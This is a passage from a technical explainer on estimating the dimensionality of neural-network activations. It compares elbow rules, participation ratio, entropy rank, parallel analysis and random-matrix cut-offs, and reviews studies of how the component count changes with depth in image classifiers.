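In the last row the curve is a straight line that coincides with its chord, so every distance is zero. The same 10,000 eigenvalues have an elbow at 100, 294 or 1,086, or no elbow, depending on how they are plotted.

The other rules give steadier answers, but not more informative ones. For the eigenvalues 1/*i*, the largest drop and the largest ratio both keep one component at either size. The second difference places the elbow at the second point, and the two-group likelihood keeps two components. These answers come from the steep start that every such curve has.

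The elbow's growth with *n* is a serious problem for comparing layers. For a general power law with exponent α, the elbow lies close to component (α*n*)^(1/(1 + α)). With α = 1.4, the chord rule picks component 4 for a layer of 16 units, component 6 for 64 units and component 15 for 512 units. Image classifiers often have more channels in later layers (ResNet-56 goes from 16 to 64), so the count could rise with depth even if the spectrum kept the same shape.

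### Whether hidden layers have elbows

Smooth spectra appear to be common. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) applied PCA to the layers of image classifiers from the AlexNet, VGG and ResNet families and found that the eigenvalues decreased smoothly, with no clear gap. They scaled the units to equal variance, but results without scaling were qualitatively similar. They therefore used a 90% variance threshold, which they called ad hoc.

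Ansuini and colleagues took the missing gap as a sign that the cloud of activations is curved. The missing gap is evidence against a cloud that fills only a few flat directions, but it doesn't establish curvature on its own, because a flat Gaussian cloud can also have a smooth spectrum, with variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their separate estimates of intrinsic dimension are stronger evidence for curvature.

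Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, measured how closely such spectra follow a power law. They passed CIFAR-10, a data set of small photographs in ten categories, through a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet-20, before and after training. On logarithmic axes, a straight line fitted every layer's spectrum with an R² of at least 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. The spectrum of the photographs had an exponent of about 1.35. After training, the last layers had exponents of 1.40 for the ResNet, 1.46 for the convolutional network and 1.53 for the fully connected one.

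The spectrum is already smooth before training, which suggests that its shape comes largely from the images. A theorem by Paquette and colleagues supports this. If Gaussian inputs have a power-law spectrum with an exponent above 1, and a layer applies random weights followed by a polynomial function, the layer's eigenvalues fall with the same exponent, apart from a slowly varying logarithmic correction. Their simulations gave similar results for ReLU, which the theorem doesn't cover. An elbow count on such a layer would reflect the statistics of photographs and the layer's width much more than what the network had learned.

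However, the fit covers only components 11 to 200, and a network that sorts images into ten categories is most likely to have a gap at or before the tenth. R² is also insensitive to modest breaks. If every eigenvalue after the fiftieth in an exact power law with exponent 1.35 were halved, a straight-line fit over the same components would still have an R² of about 0.98. The result rules out a dramatic break in the middle of the spectra, but not a modest one there or any break at or before the tenth component.

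Jiang, Zhou and Huang (2020), in *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, found a break in that range. They trained networks with up to eight hidden layers, typically of 200 units each, to recognise the ten handwritten digits. The eigenvalues dropped abruptly around the tenth component, and the first ten components held more than 95% of the variance. The drop was clearer in deeper layers. It was also visible on logarithmic axes, so it can't be an effect of the plot like the elbows in the table above. Some of the deeper layers had several such drops, so applying an elbow rule there still means choosing among them.

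A break at about that point is unsurprising because the task is to sort images into ten digits. If a layer moves all images of one digit close together, most of the variance lies between the ten class averages, which span at most nine dimensions after centring. In an extreme form of this clustering, known as neural collapse, the activations for each class nearly coincide. Jiang and colleagues also used an unusual training method that gave each hidden layer its own fixed classifier with ten outputs. Each layer therefore learned directly from the ten categories, which may have made the break appear earlier and more sharply than in an ordinary network.

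The number of categories may help explain why Ansuini and colleagues saw no gap. ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train their networks, has about 1,000 categories, so a similar gap would come near the thousandth component. The last hidden layer of some of their networks has only 512 units, and therefore at most 512 components. A network trained without categories has no such reason to show a gap. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) found power-law decay in a network trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs. The decay was slower than 1/*i* in the intermediate layers and faster in the final ones.

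Recordings from the brain show a similar pattern. Carsen Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (2020) recounts that the mice saw large sets of images, including 2,800 from ImageNet, and that for natural images the variances fell as a power law with an exponent close to 1. This is almost exactly the curve in the derivation above. For a perfect 1/*i* spectrum, 2,800 images would give at most 2,799 components, and the chord rule would place the elbow at component 53. For the same cortex and only 700 images, the rule would place it at component 26.

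The mouse result also suggests why a smooth spectrum might be useful. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, the exponent was always slightly above 1, and mathematically it can't be much smaller in a well-behaved code. If the images vary along *d* dimensions and the exponent is below 1 + 2/*d*, the response surface must be fractal, so tiny changes in an image can cause large changes in the response. The spectrum can decline slowly enough to leave room for fine detail and fast enough to keep the response smooth without having a point at which the important components stop.

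Evidence is mixed on whether language model activations have a clear elbow. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that the eigenvalues of a language model's activations decay slowly and roughly as a power law, with a slope that varies by layer. However, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that at layer 4 of Pythia-160M, the first component accounts for 93.3% of the variance and the second for 0.7%, a ratio of about 126. Any elbow rule would detect this gap. Training creates it, since in three randomly initialised copies of the network the first component accounts for less than 5% of the variance at the same layer.

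A count of one would correctly describe the variance there, but we would learn very little about the layer from it. The other 767 directions share the remaining 6.7% of the variance, and the second component holds only about a ninth of that. Any structure in these directions is invisible on an ordinary scree plot, because they all lie almost flat along the bottom.

### Where an elbow rule works

Elbow rules work well when the data consist of a few strong directions plus weak noise that is roughly equal in all directions. Zhu and Ghodsi simulated this case with 200 points in 50 dimensions. They placed the points in a random five-dimensional subspace, then added independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 to every coordinate. This gives five directions a true variance of 1.56 and the other 45 a true variance of 0.56. Sampling error spreads out the estimated variances within each group,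 but the two-group method still found five strong directions.

Zhu and Ghodsi also checked the two-group method against search results in one real example, a table of word counts for 1,033 medical documents. The table has up to 1,033 components, and search engines often work better after discarding the smaller ones. The method kept 138. When Zhu and Ghodsi ran 30 test searches with different numbers of components, the results were best very close to 138. For a hidden layer, the equivalent is the validation-set check that Levin and colleagues used.

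Even without such a check, a researcher can test whether an elbow comes from the data by changing the plot. In the ten-unit layer, the chord rule picks the fourth point whether the plot shows eigenvalues, singular values or logarithms, and it still does so if the plot stops at component 8 or 6. For the smooth 1/*i* curve, each of these changes moves the elbow.

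## Other counting rules and corrections for sampling noise

Many hidden layers have smooth spectra, so researchers often use rules that don't depend on finding a bend. The table shows the main rules applied to the ten-unit layer, whose eigenvalues are 40, 25, 15, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1. Most of the elbow rules kept three of this layer's components.

| Rule | What it measures | Ten-unit layer |
|---|---|---|
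| Variance threshold, 90% | Leading components needed to reach 90% of the variance | 6 |
| Variance threshold, 95% | The same, for 95% | 7 |
| Variance threshold, 99% | The same, for 99% | 9 |
| Above average | Components whose eigenvalue exceeds the mean eigenvalue, here 10 | 3 |
| Participation ratio | (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² | 4.0 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is component *i*'s share of the variance | 5.4 |

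The eigenvalues add up to 100 and their squares to 2,518, so the participation ratio is 100² / 2,518, or 3.97. The entropy of the shares is 1.69, so the entropy effective rank is *e* to the power 1.69, or 5.4. The above-average rule is essentially the one Shultz and Elman applied to their standardised contributions.

Researchers have used thresholds of 90%, 95% and 99% for hidden layers, and even in this small layer, raising the threshold from 90% to 99% increases the count from six to nine. Janik and Witaszczyk objected to the arbitrary parameter and used the entropy effective rank because it has no such parameter. If *k* components share the variance equally and the rest have none, the entropy effective rank and the participation ratio both equal *k*.

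A rule without a threshold still involves a choice, though. Both measures belong to a family that ecologists use to count species:

*D* = (Σ *p*ᵢ^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*)).

A larger *q* gives more weight to the large shares. At *q* = 0 the formula counts every component with nonzero variance, which gives 10 for the ten-unit layer. The result approaches the entropy effective rank (5.4) as *q* approaches 1, and equals the participation ratio (4.0) at *q* = 2. As *q* grows without limit, the result approaches one divided by the largest share (2.5). The result never rises as *q* increases, so a spectrum's participation ratio can't exceed its entropy effective rank.

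### What the small eigenvalues contribute

The rules disagree mainly because they weight the tail of the spectrum differently. In the ten-unit layer, the last seven components hold 20% of the variance. They contribute 41% of the entropy but less than 3% of the sum of squares, so they barely affect the participation ratio.

The difference grows with width. Suppose the first three eigenvalues stay at 40, 25 and 15, while more and more components share the remaining 20% equally:

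| Components sharing the last 20% | 7 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Participation ratio | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Entropy effective rank | 5.5 | 9.4 | 14.9 |
| 90% threshold | 7 | 53 | 503 |

A layer with 1,003 units therefore has about 4, 15 or 503 effective dimensions, depending on the rule. The rules also give very different counts on real data. For the pooled metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, it took 60 to 110 components to explain 90% of the variance, but the participation ratio averaged 13.8. The choice of rule mattered much less for relative comparisons. The participation ratio and the entropy effective rank put the six prompt wordings they tried in almost the same order.

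Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) mention in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that if the participation ratio is *k*, the *k* largest components typically hold 70–80% of the variance. The participation ratio is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many components hold most of the variance, but a poor guide to how many directions a later layer could use.

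At layer 4 of Pythia-160M, the first component explains 93.3% of the variance. The participation ratio therefore can't exceed 1.15, and the entropy effective rank can't exceed 2, however the other components share the rest. A 90% variance threshold counts one component, while a 95% threshold counts at least four because no other component explains more than 0.7%.

### Parallel analysis

None of these rules accounts for sampling noise. Even if a layer's units were independent, a finite sample would contain small accidental correlations between them, and PCA would collect these into leading components with above-average variance. The psychologist John Horn proposed parallel analysis in 1965 to correct the above-average rule for this by comparing the real spectrum with the spectra of random tables of the same size.

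The popular modern version makes its random tables by shuffling the real one. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) gives the steps:

1. Centre the activation matrix and compute its singular values.
2. Shuffle each column separately. Every unit keeps its own set of activations, but they no longer line up with the other units' activations for the same inputs.
3. Compute the singular values of the shuffled matrix. Repeat until there are 19 shuffled versions.
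4. If the largest real singular value exceeds the largest one from every shuffle, keep the first component. Then compare the second-largest values, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

With 19 shuffles, the error rate is about 5%, because a real table no different from the shuffled ones would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking highest.

The two-unit layer from the start shows how this test works and why it needs enough inputs. The layer's first eigenvalue is 4.9. Its five inputs can be ordered in 120 ways, and only two of these, the original order and its exact reverse, give an eigenvalue that high. A single shuffle therefore has a 1 in 60 chance of matching the real data, but with 19 shuffles there is a 27% chance that at least one will, and the component then fails the test. With 100 inputs, that chance would be negligible.

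Parallel analysis has performed well on data with a known number of components. Zwick and Velicer compared five rules across 96 conditions in 1986, and parallel analysis was one of the two that generally did best. The above-average rule tended to keep far too many components. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) describes parallel analysis as a standard textbook method.

The shuffling test is less helpful for hidden layers, where the data often have many rows. As the number of rows *N* grows, the accidental correlations shrink towards zero, and the shuffled eigenvalues approach the variances of the individual units. If the units have equal variance, the test then reduces to the above-average rule. A researcher who records 10 million image positions from a 16-channel layer has little accidental correlation to correct.

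A very strong component can also hide weaker ones, an effect called shadowing. Shuffling a column breaks its link with the other columns but preserves its variance, including the part that came from the strong component. Suppose 1,000 units each have a noise variance of 1, and a strong component adds a total variance of 1,000, spread evenly over the units. Every unit now has a variance of 2, so the shuffled tables have twice the variance of the real noise. With 4,000 rows, a second component would need an eigenvalue of about 4.5 to pass, although noise alone would reach only 2.25. Statisticians have developed versions that remove strong components before testing the weaker ones, but *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) finds that the existing versions are still sensitive to large signals.

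A further problem is specific to neural networks. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) points out that rotating the activations leaves their spectrum unchanged but can change the shuffled spectrum. For example, if two uncorrelated units have variances of 100 and 1, shuffling barely changes the eigenvalues, so the first eigenvalue, 100, doesn't exceed the shuffled ones and parallel analysis keeps nothing. Rotating the same activations by 45 degrees gives both units a variance of 50.5 and makes them strongly correlated. Shuffling destroys this correlation and gives two eigenvalues near 50.5. The first eigenvalue of the unshuffled data is still 100, well above both, so parallel analysis keeps one component.

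In many transformers, a programmer could rotate the residual stream and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, leaving every output the same. A count that changes under such a rotation therefore depends on more than what the network computes. This objection is weaker for a ReLU layer, because ReLU acts on each unit separately and so gives the units' own axes a special role.

### Cut-offs from random matrix theory

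The Marchenko–Pastur law predicts the spectrum of pure noise without any shuffling. Take a table with *N* rows and *d* columns whose entries are independent, with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². If the table is large, nearly all its eigenvalues lie between

σ²(1 − √(*d*/*N*))² and σ²(1 + √(*d*/*N*))².

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) gives the law for singular values. Squaring the limits and dividing by *N* produces this form.

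For *d* = 1,000, *N* = 4,000 and σ² = 1, √(*d*/*N*) is 0.5, so the eigenvalues run from 0.25 to 2.25. The largest is nine times the smallest, even though every direction has a true variance of 1. The above-average rule would keep hundreds of these noise components, while a cut-off at the upper edge, 2.25, would keep essentially none.

The edge also limits what anyone can detect. In the standard model of a few real directions plus noise, a direction stands out only if its true variance exceeds σ²(1 + √(*d*/*N*)), which is 1.5 here. A real direction with a true variance of 1.4 therefore can't be distinguished from noise. If the true variance is 3, the direction stands out, but its eigenvalue is too high, at about 3.4.

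Staats and colleagues applied the law to the weights of three language models (BERT, Pythia and Llama), not to their activations. The law suits weights well because a network's initial weights are independent random numbers, so any departure from it must come from training. Where the weight spectra departed from the law, the weight directions overlapped substantially with principal components of the activations. Some of these departures were below the law's lower edge, so a cut-off that keeps only large values would have missed them.

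In 2014, Matan Gavish and David Donoho derived a stricter cut-off, chosen to reconstruct a clean table from a noisy one as accurately as possible. A component just above the Marchenko–Pastur edge is usually real, but noise distorts its direction so much that keeping it adds more error than dropping it. For a square table with known noise, they keep singular values above (4/√3)σ√*N*, or about 2.31σ√*N*. This corresponds to an eigenvalue of 5.33σ², compared with an edge of 4σ². For the 4,000 × 1,000 table, the cut-off is 3.09σ² and the edge is 2.25σ².

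If the noise level is unknown, their method estimates it from the median singular value. The ten-unit layer was measured on 101 inputs, and for a table of that shape the threshold is about 1.60 times the median. The median is 18.7, so the threshold is 29.9. The first three singular values (63, 50 and 39) exceed it and the fourth (22) doesn't, which again gives a count of three.

The Marchenko–Pastur edge gives a less certain count for the same layer, because it depends on how the noise variance σ² is estimated. If σ² is the average variance of all ten components, the edge is 17.3 and two components exceed it. Averaging only the last seven lowers the edge to 4.94, and four components exceed it, the fourth with an eigenvalue of 5. The formula is exact for infinitely large tables, provided the estimate of σ² is accurate.

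Hidden activations violate most of the assumptions behind these cut-offs. Units differ in variance, ReLU activations contain many exact zeros, and transformers can produce extremely large values at a few tokens. Rows from the same text or image also aren't independent. A table of 4,000 such rows may contain no more information than a much smaller table of independent ones, in which case the real noise edge is higher than the formula gives. Shuffling values one at a time ignores this dependence too. In genetics, Zhou, Marron and Wright have used a version that shuffles blocks of values, and the natural equivalent for activations would be to shuffle whole texts or images as blocks.

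The smooth spectra common in hidden layers are another difficulty, because they have no separate group of small, noisy eigenvalues from which to estimate σ².

A frozen network usually has no measurement noise, so the same image produces the same activations every time, down to the smallest component. A component falls below a noise cut-off when accidental correlations in a sample of that size could have produced its variance. It may still be an exact response to the input, and later layers may use it.

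### Why small samples lower the participation ratio

Too few inputs don't just add scatter to the participation ratio. They push it down. The reason is easiest to see from a formula that gives the same value without any eigenvalues. If *x*ᵢ is the centred activation vector for input *i*, then

PR = (average of |*x*ᵢ|²)² / (average of (*x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ)² over all pairs *i*, *j*).

The dot product *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If the activations have a true variance of 1 in each of *d* directions, the right answer is *d*.

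- The squared length |*x*ᵢ|² is about *d*, so the numerator is about *d*².
- For two different inputs, the squared dot product averages *d*.
- But the pairs include each input paired with itself, and there the squared dot product is about *d*².

One pair in every *N* is a self-pair, so the denominator is about *d* + *d*²/*N*. This gives

PR ≈ *d*² / (*d* + *d*²/*N*) = *dN* / (*d* + *N*).

With 500 inputs, the estimate for a layer with 4,096 true dimensions is 4,096 × 500 / 4,596, or about 446. For a layer with 100 true dimensions it is about 83, which is much closer to the true value. The bias therefore makes differences between layers look smaller. Layers with 100 and 1,000 true dimensions would appear to have about 83 and 333, so a tenfold difference would look fourfold.

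Other rules have similar problems. The 90% threshold should give 3,687 components for the 4,096-dimensional cloud, but with 500 inputs it can't give more than 450.

Chun and colleagues derive a more general version:

1/(measured PR) ≈ 1/(number of inputs) + 1/(number of recorded units) + 1/(true PR).

Electrical resistances in parallel combine in the same way. The middle term applies when the recorded units are a sample from a larger population, as in brain recordings. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit, so the estimate only needs correcting for the limited number of inputs.

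This formula assumes that all the activation vectors have similar lengths. If a few are much longer than the rest, Chun and colleagues multiply the number of inputs by an effective fraction, which is the square of the average |*x*ᵢ|² divided by the average |*x*ᵢ|⁴. If this fraction is 1%, 10,000 tokens limit the participation ratio about as severely as 100 tokens with activation vectors of similar length would.

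The formula can also estimate how much table size affects the results of Schaeffer and colleagues. The metaphors had an average participation ratio of 9.3 within each language model, based on 50 responses per topic, and 13.8 when the models were pooled, based on 750 responses. Correcting both figures for the number of responses gives about 11.4 and 14.1, which reduces the gap from 4.5 to 2.7. The calculation is approximate because it applies the formula to averages over many topics and models.

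Some researchers measure the participation ratio on subsets of increasing size and treat its growth rate as a property of the network or brain area. *Structure is in the zoom* (2026) shows that this rate needs a baseline, because when a researcher adds classes, the participation ratio may rise only because there are more rows. The paper separates the growth that random subsets of the same sizes also show from the growth that comes from adding inputs in a meaningful order, such as one class at a time.

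In *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) measured the participation ratio in three language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each condition had 200 questions, so no count could exceed 199. As a simpler precaution, Vera repeated the measurement with 25, 50, 100 and 150 questions, and the main differences between conditions stayed qualitatively the same. This supports the comparisons but not the absolute values, because the bias shrinks all the estimates and tends to preserve their order if every condition has the same number of questions.

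### A corrected estimator

Chun and colleagues correct the bias by leaving out the self-pairs that cause it. In the equal-variance example, the denominator becomes *d* and the ratio becomes *d*²/*d* = *d*, whatever the number of inputs.

Centring complicates the full calculation because the true mean is unknown, and subtracting the sample mean mixes a little of every input into every other one. Chun and colleagues therefore start from the uncentred activations and write the numerator and denominator as combinations of five averages, some of which involve three or four inputs at once. Each average uses only sets of different inputs, so the method needs at least four rows. The resulting numerator and denominator are unbiased, but their ratio still has a small bias because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. The calculation takes about as long to run as the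 uncorrected one. A version that corrects only for the sampling of rows suits networks whose units are all available.

They first tested the estimator on artificial data with 50 true dimensions and noise of variance 0.2 added to every entry. In one test they varied the number of inputs and kept the number of units at 100, and in the other they varied the number of units and kept the number of inputs at 200. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50, apart from a very small bias in the smallest samples. For 200 inputs and 100 units, their formula predicts an uncorrected estimate of about 29, ignoring the noise.

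They also tested it on Llama 3, a language model with 4,096 units per layer, using the vector of the last token from each of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. When they sampled fewer sentences, the uncorrected estimate for the last layer fell, while the row-corrected one stayed nearly constant. Correcting only for the number of units made almost no difference, as expected, since every unit was recorded.

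With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimates were far too low but still followed the general profile across layers. The corrected estimates showed finer differences that the bias had hidden. No one knows the true dimensionality of Llama's activations, so this test shows only that the estimate is stable. The evidence for its accuracy comes from the artificial data. The correction also assumes that the inputs are independent draws from the population of interest. It can't make up for sentences that all cover the same subjects, or for thousands of tokens from a handful of texts.

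### When noise raises the estimate

Noise in the recorded values has the opposite effect. If it adds the same variance to every direction, it flattens the spectrum, and the layer appears to use more dimensions. Adding 2 to each eigenvalue of the ten-unit layer raises its participation ratio from 4.0 to 4.9, its entropy effective rank from 5.4 to 6.5, and its 90% count from six to seven.

Averages of a frozen network's activations can have this problem, though its raw activations don't. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) studied small language models with 768 units per layer, trained from different random starting points. Oskin placed each token at a fixed position in many different texts, averaged a layer's state over those texts, and put the averages in a table with one row per token. Because each average comes from a limited number of texts, it contains an error whose variance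 is the token's variance across texts divided by the number of texts. This error is roughly equal in all directions, so it raises the participation ratio. Its size also varied widely between models, because the variance across texts differed by a factor of 700.

To correct for sampling noise, Oskin split the texts into two halves, built a separate table from each, and multiplied the values in one table by those in the other. Multiplying values within a single table, as for an ordinary covariance matrix, squares the error. The errors in the two halves are independent, so their products average to zero, while the part that both halves share remains.

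The correction changed every model's participation ratio by less than one. Averaged over the first five layers, the ratio was between 98 and 107 for the five models that trained successfully and between 30 and 46 for the three that trained badly, so noise can't explain the difference. Oskin also presents the split as a remedy for small-sample bias, but it can't correct for having too few tokens, because both halves contain the same ones.

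Chun and colleagues use the same idea for brain recordings, where a neuron's response to an image varies from one showing to the next. They need only two recordings of the same neurons responding to the same images. The method removes noise that is independent between the two recordings, but not slow drifts that affect both.

### Comparing layers of different widths

A fair comparison between layers uses the same inputs, number of rows, row layout, centring, scaling, recording point, counting rule and threshold. With one row per image position, the early layers of ResNet-56 produce 16 times as many rows as the late ones. The researcher can match the counts by taking the same number of positions from every image in both.

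Using the same number of rows for every layer doesn't equalize the sampling error, because the error depends on *d*/*N*. With 4,000 independent rows, the noise edge is 1.27σ² for a layer of 64 units and 2.25σ² for one of 1,000. The safest approach is to collect enough rows for the widest layer, then repeat the analysis with half of them. If the counts change noticeably, the sample is too small.

Some rules, like the chord rule, depend on width even with unlimited data. Suppose a designer expands the ten-unit layer with 30 units that never respond. The mean eigenvalue falls from 10 to 2.5, so the above-average rule keeps seven components instead of three, although the layer represents the same thing as before. The variance thresholds, the participation ratio and the entropy effective rank don't change when the designer adds silent units or duplicates every unit, so they are better suited to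 comparing layers of different widths.

Whether the result is reported as a count or as a share of the layer's width can also change the conclusion. If a layer of 16 units has an effective dimensionality of 12 and a layer of 64 units has 24, the count doubles but the share halves, from 75% to 37.5%. The count describes how many directions the next layer receives, and the share describes how fully the layer uses its units. Janik and Witaszczyk plot each layer's effective dimension and show its number of channels as a dashed line on the same graph, so readers can see both.

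## How the count changes with depth in image classifiers

In many image classifiers, the number of components rises through the early layers and falls towards the output. There are exceptions, and part of the pattern comes from the way researchers count. Most published layer-by-layer profiles use variance thresholds or estimates of intrinsic dimension, not elbow rules. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) uses the Kneedle elbow rule, but to pick one number of components for each data set, not for each layer. Jiang, Zhou and Huang came close to an elbow profile with their digit classifiers, whose spectra had a visible drop near the tenth component that became clearer with depth. In 2026, Gong and colleagues still used a 90% variance threshold for their tabular model.

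### Counts at a fixed share of the variance

To shrink five image classifiers, Garg and colleagues counted the components in each convolutional layer and trained new networks with that many channels per layer. They counted the components needed to explain 99.9% of the variance, treating each image position as a row and recording the weighted sums before ReLU. Three of the classifiers are VGG networks, which are plain stacks of convolutional layers grouped into blocks. A pooling step between blocks halves the height and width of the grid. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs like CIFAR-10, but with 100 categories.

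| Block | Channels per layer | VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 | VGG-19 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 11, 42 | 11, 45 | 6, 30 |
| 2 | 128 | 103, 118 | 97, 114 | 49, 100 |
| 3 | 256 | 238, 249, 249 | 231, 241, 245, 242 | 169, 189, 205, 210 |
| 4 | 512 | 424, 271, 160 | 473, 388, 146, 92 | 400, 455, 480, 490 |
| 5 | 512 | 36, 38, 42 | 31, 39, 42, 212 | 492, 492, 492, 492 |

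Much of the rise in the count follows the number of channels. From the fourth to the seventh layer of the CIFAR-10 network, the count is at least 92% of the number of channels, so it roughly doubles when the channels double. The first layer has 64 channels but can have at most 27 components, because its filters cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours and so all combine the same 27 numbers.

The fall in the count is more informative, because the width stays at 512 throughout the last two blocks. On CIFAR-10, the count drops from 424 to 36. On ImageNet, it keeps rising and levels off at 492. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks have the same convolutional layers, so the difference must come from the data. But ImageNet has ten times as many categories as CIFAR-100, and networks usually process its photographs at 224 × 224 pixels, against 32 × 32 for CIFAR. We can't tell from these counts whether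 the number of categories or the image size explains the difference.

In AlexNet, an older and shallower design, the count falls after the third layer partly because the layers get narrower. The five convolutional layers have 64, 192, 384, 256 and 256 channels, and their counts on CIFAR-100 were 44, 119, 304, 251 and 230. With only 256 channels, the fourth layer could not have matched the third layer's 304 components. As a share of width, the count rises from 79% in the third layer to 98% in the fourth, then falls to 90% in the fifth.

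MobileNet, a compact network, has the strangest profile. Garg and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 after replacing its channel-by-channel filters with ordinary ones. The count peaks at 235, drops to 2 in several layers with 512 channels, and recovers to 24 and 16 in the last two layers. It can recover because ReLU can spread activations that lie near a low-dimensional plane into new directions, and because later weights can amplify the 0.1% of the variance that the rule leaves out. A layer with a count of 2 can therefore pass on information outside its two main components.

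Garg and colleagues guessed that layers after the count's peak add little, and removed them. VGG-16 went from 13 convolutional layers to 7, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 94.07% to 93.36%. VGG-19 went from 16 to 7, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 72.09% to 73.03%. The new networks were also narrower, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of depth. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, they removed layers one at a time from the end, retraining after each removal. Accuracy began to fall only when they reached the layers where the count was still rising.

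### Image size and the tail pattern

Richter, Shenk and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Space Saturation during Training*, found a reason why late layers might do so little. They measured layer saturation, a variance-threshold count divided by the layer's width. By this measure, Garg's VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 falls from 97% saturation at the end of the third block to 7% at the start of the fifth.

ResNet-18 is a network with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. It was trained on CIFAR-10 three times, with only the image size changed between runs. Enlarging a photograph adds no information, and the number of categories stayed at ten.

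| Image size in pixels | Saturation profile | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | High in early layers, low in later ones | 84.61% |
| 224 × 224 | Fairly even | 92.55% |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | Low in early layers, high in later ones | 86.77% |

So changing the image size alone can create, remove or reverse a fall in the count with depth. This makes image size a plausible cause of the difference between Garg's CIFAR and ImageNet profiles, though the number of categories may also contribute.

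Richter and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations of each layer. Where saturation was low, the probes hardly improved from one layer to the next. In some networks with skip connections, the probes got worse, which suggests that the useful signal was bypassing those layers. Richter and colleagues call a stretch of low saturation a tail pattern if it covers at least three consecutive layers and its average saturation is at least 50% below the average of the other layers.

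The likely mechanism involves the receptive field, the patch of the input that can affect a single activation. It grows with depth, and once it covers the whole image, further layers can't draw on any more of the input. ResNet-18's receptive field reaches 435 × 435 pixels, far larger than a 32 × 32 CIFAR image. Richter and colleagues replaced the network's first two layers, which shrink the image, with a single layer that doesn't. This cut the receptive field to 109 × 109 pixels, removed the tail, and raised accuracy on 32 × 32 images from 83.46% to 94.51%. Since 109 pixels is still more than three times the width of the image, a large receptive field doesn't always produce a tail.

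Width had a different effect. On a ten-category subset of ImageNet, the average saturation of ResNet-18 was 12.1% at full width, 20.7% at half width and 47.3% at one-eighth width, so an eightfold cut in width roughly halved the number of components. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, offers an explanation for the low saturation of wide layers. In the last hidden layer of a sufficiently wide network, the units tend to form groups that carry the same information and differ only by independent noise. These extra copies add width but few strong components.

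The count also depends on the threshold. Richter and colleagues trained 40 copies of VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and added up the components across all layers, which have 5,860 dimensions in total. The sum averaged 215 components at a 90% threshold, 765 at 99% and 2,613 at 99.99%.

### The rise and fall of intrinsic dimension

Ansuini and colleagues asked how many coordinates a layer's activations need if the cloud may be curved. They used TwoNN, an estimator that looks only at each point's two nearest neighbours:

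1. For each activation vector, find the distance *r*₁ to its nearest neighbour and the distance *r*₂ to its second nearest.
2. Calculate the ratio μ = *r*₂/*r*₁.
3. Find the dimension *d* that best fits all the ratios. If the points are spread evenly at this scale, the chance that μ exceeds *x* is *x*⁻ᵈ. The best fit is then the number of points divided by the sum of ln μ.

In high dimensions, a small increase in a ball's radius greatly increases its volume, so a point's second-nearest neighbour is only slightly farther away than its nearest. The median ratio of the two distances is 2 in one dimension, 1.04 in 18 and 1.007 in 100. High dimensions are therefore hard to measure, and Ansuini and colleagues treat estimates above about 20 as lower bounds.

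They first adapted a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet to 1,440 computer-generated images of 40 objects, each shown from 36 views. The intrinsic dimension rose at the first pooling layer and fell at every later one. At the fourth pooling layer, which has about 100,000 units, it was about 19.

Next they examined 14 networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, eight VGGs and five ResNets. They took 500 images from each of the seven largest categories, estimated the dimension of each category separately, and averaged the results. In the VGGs and ResNets, the estimate peaked at 100 to 120 between 20% and 40% of the way through the network. It rose less in AlexNet. In the output layer, the estimate was often about ten.

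Ansuini and colleagues connect this last figure to the number of categories in ImageNet, roughly 1,000, because ten two-valued coordinates are just enough to label that many (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The argument is weak because they measured one category at a time, and coordinates that distinguish categories need not vary within a category.

They also estimated the dimension of the last hidden layer's activations using about 2,000 training images from all categories. The estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet, and networks with lower estimates made fewer errors on new images (the correlation between dimension and error was 0.94). However, when they trained the same VGG-16 design 50 times on CIFAR-10, the correlation between dimension and accuracy was −0.003. The 50 copies had nearly equal accuracies, so there was little variation to predict. The strong correlation was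 found across different architectures, and it doesn't establish that lowering the dimension of a given network would improve it.

### Eighteen coordinates, two hundred components

In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, which has 4,096 units, TwoNN estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 18, but 90% of the variance needed about 200 components. Ansuini and colleagues checked whether TwoNN was missing most of the dimensions. They generated a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance matrix, and therefore the same principal components and variances, and ran TwoNN on it. The estimate was about a hundred times higher than for the real activations and grew as they added points, while the estimate for the real activations was stable. The difference must therefore come from structure that PCA can't detect, such as curvature.

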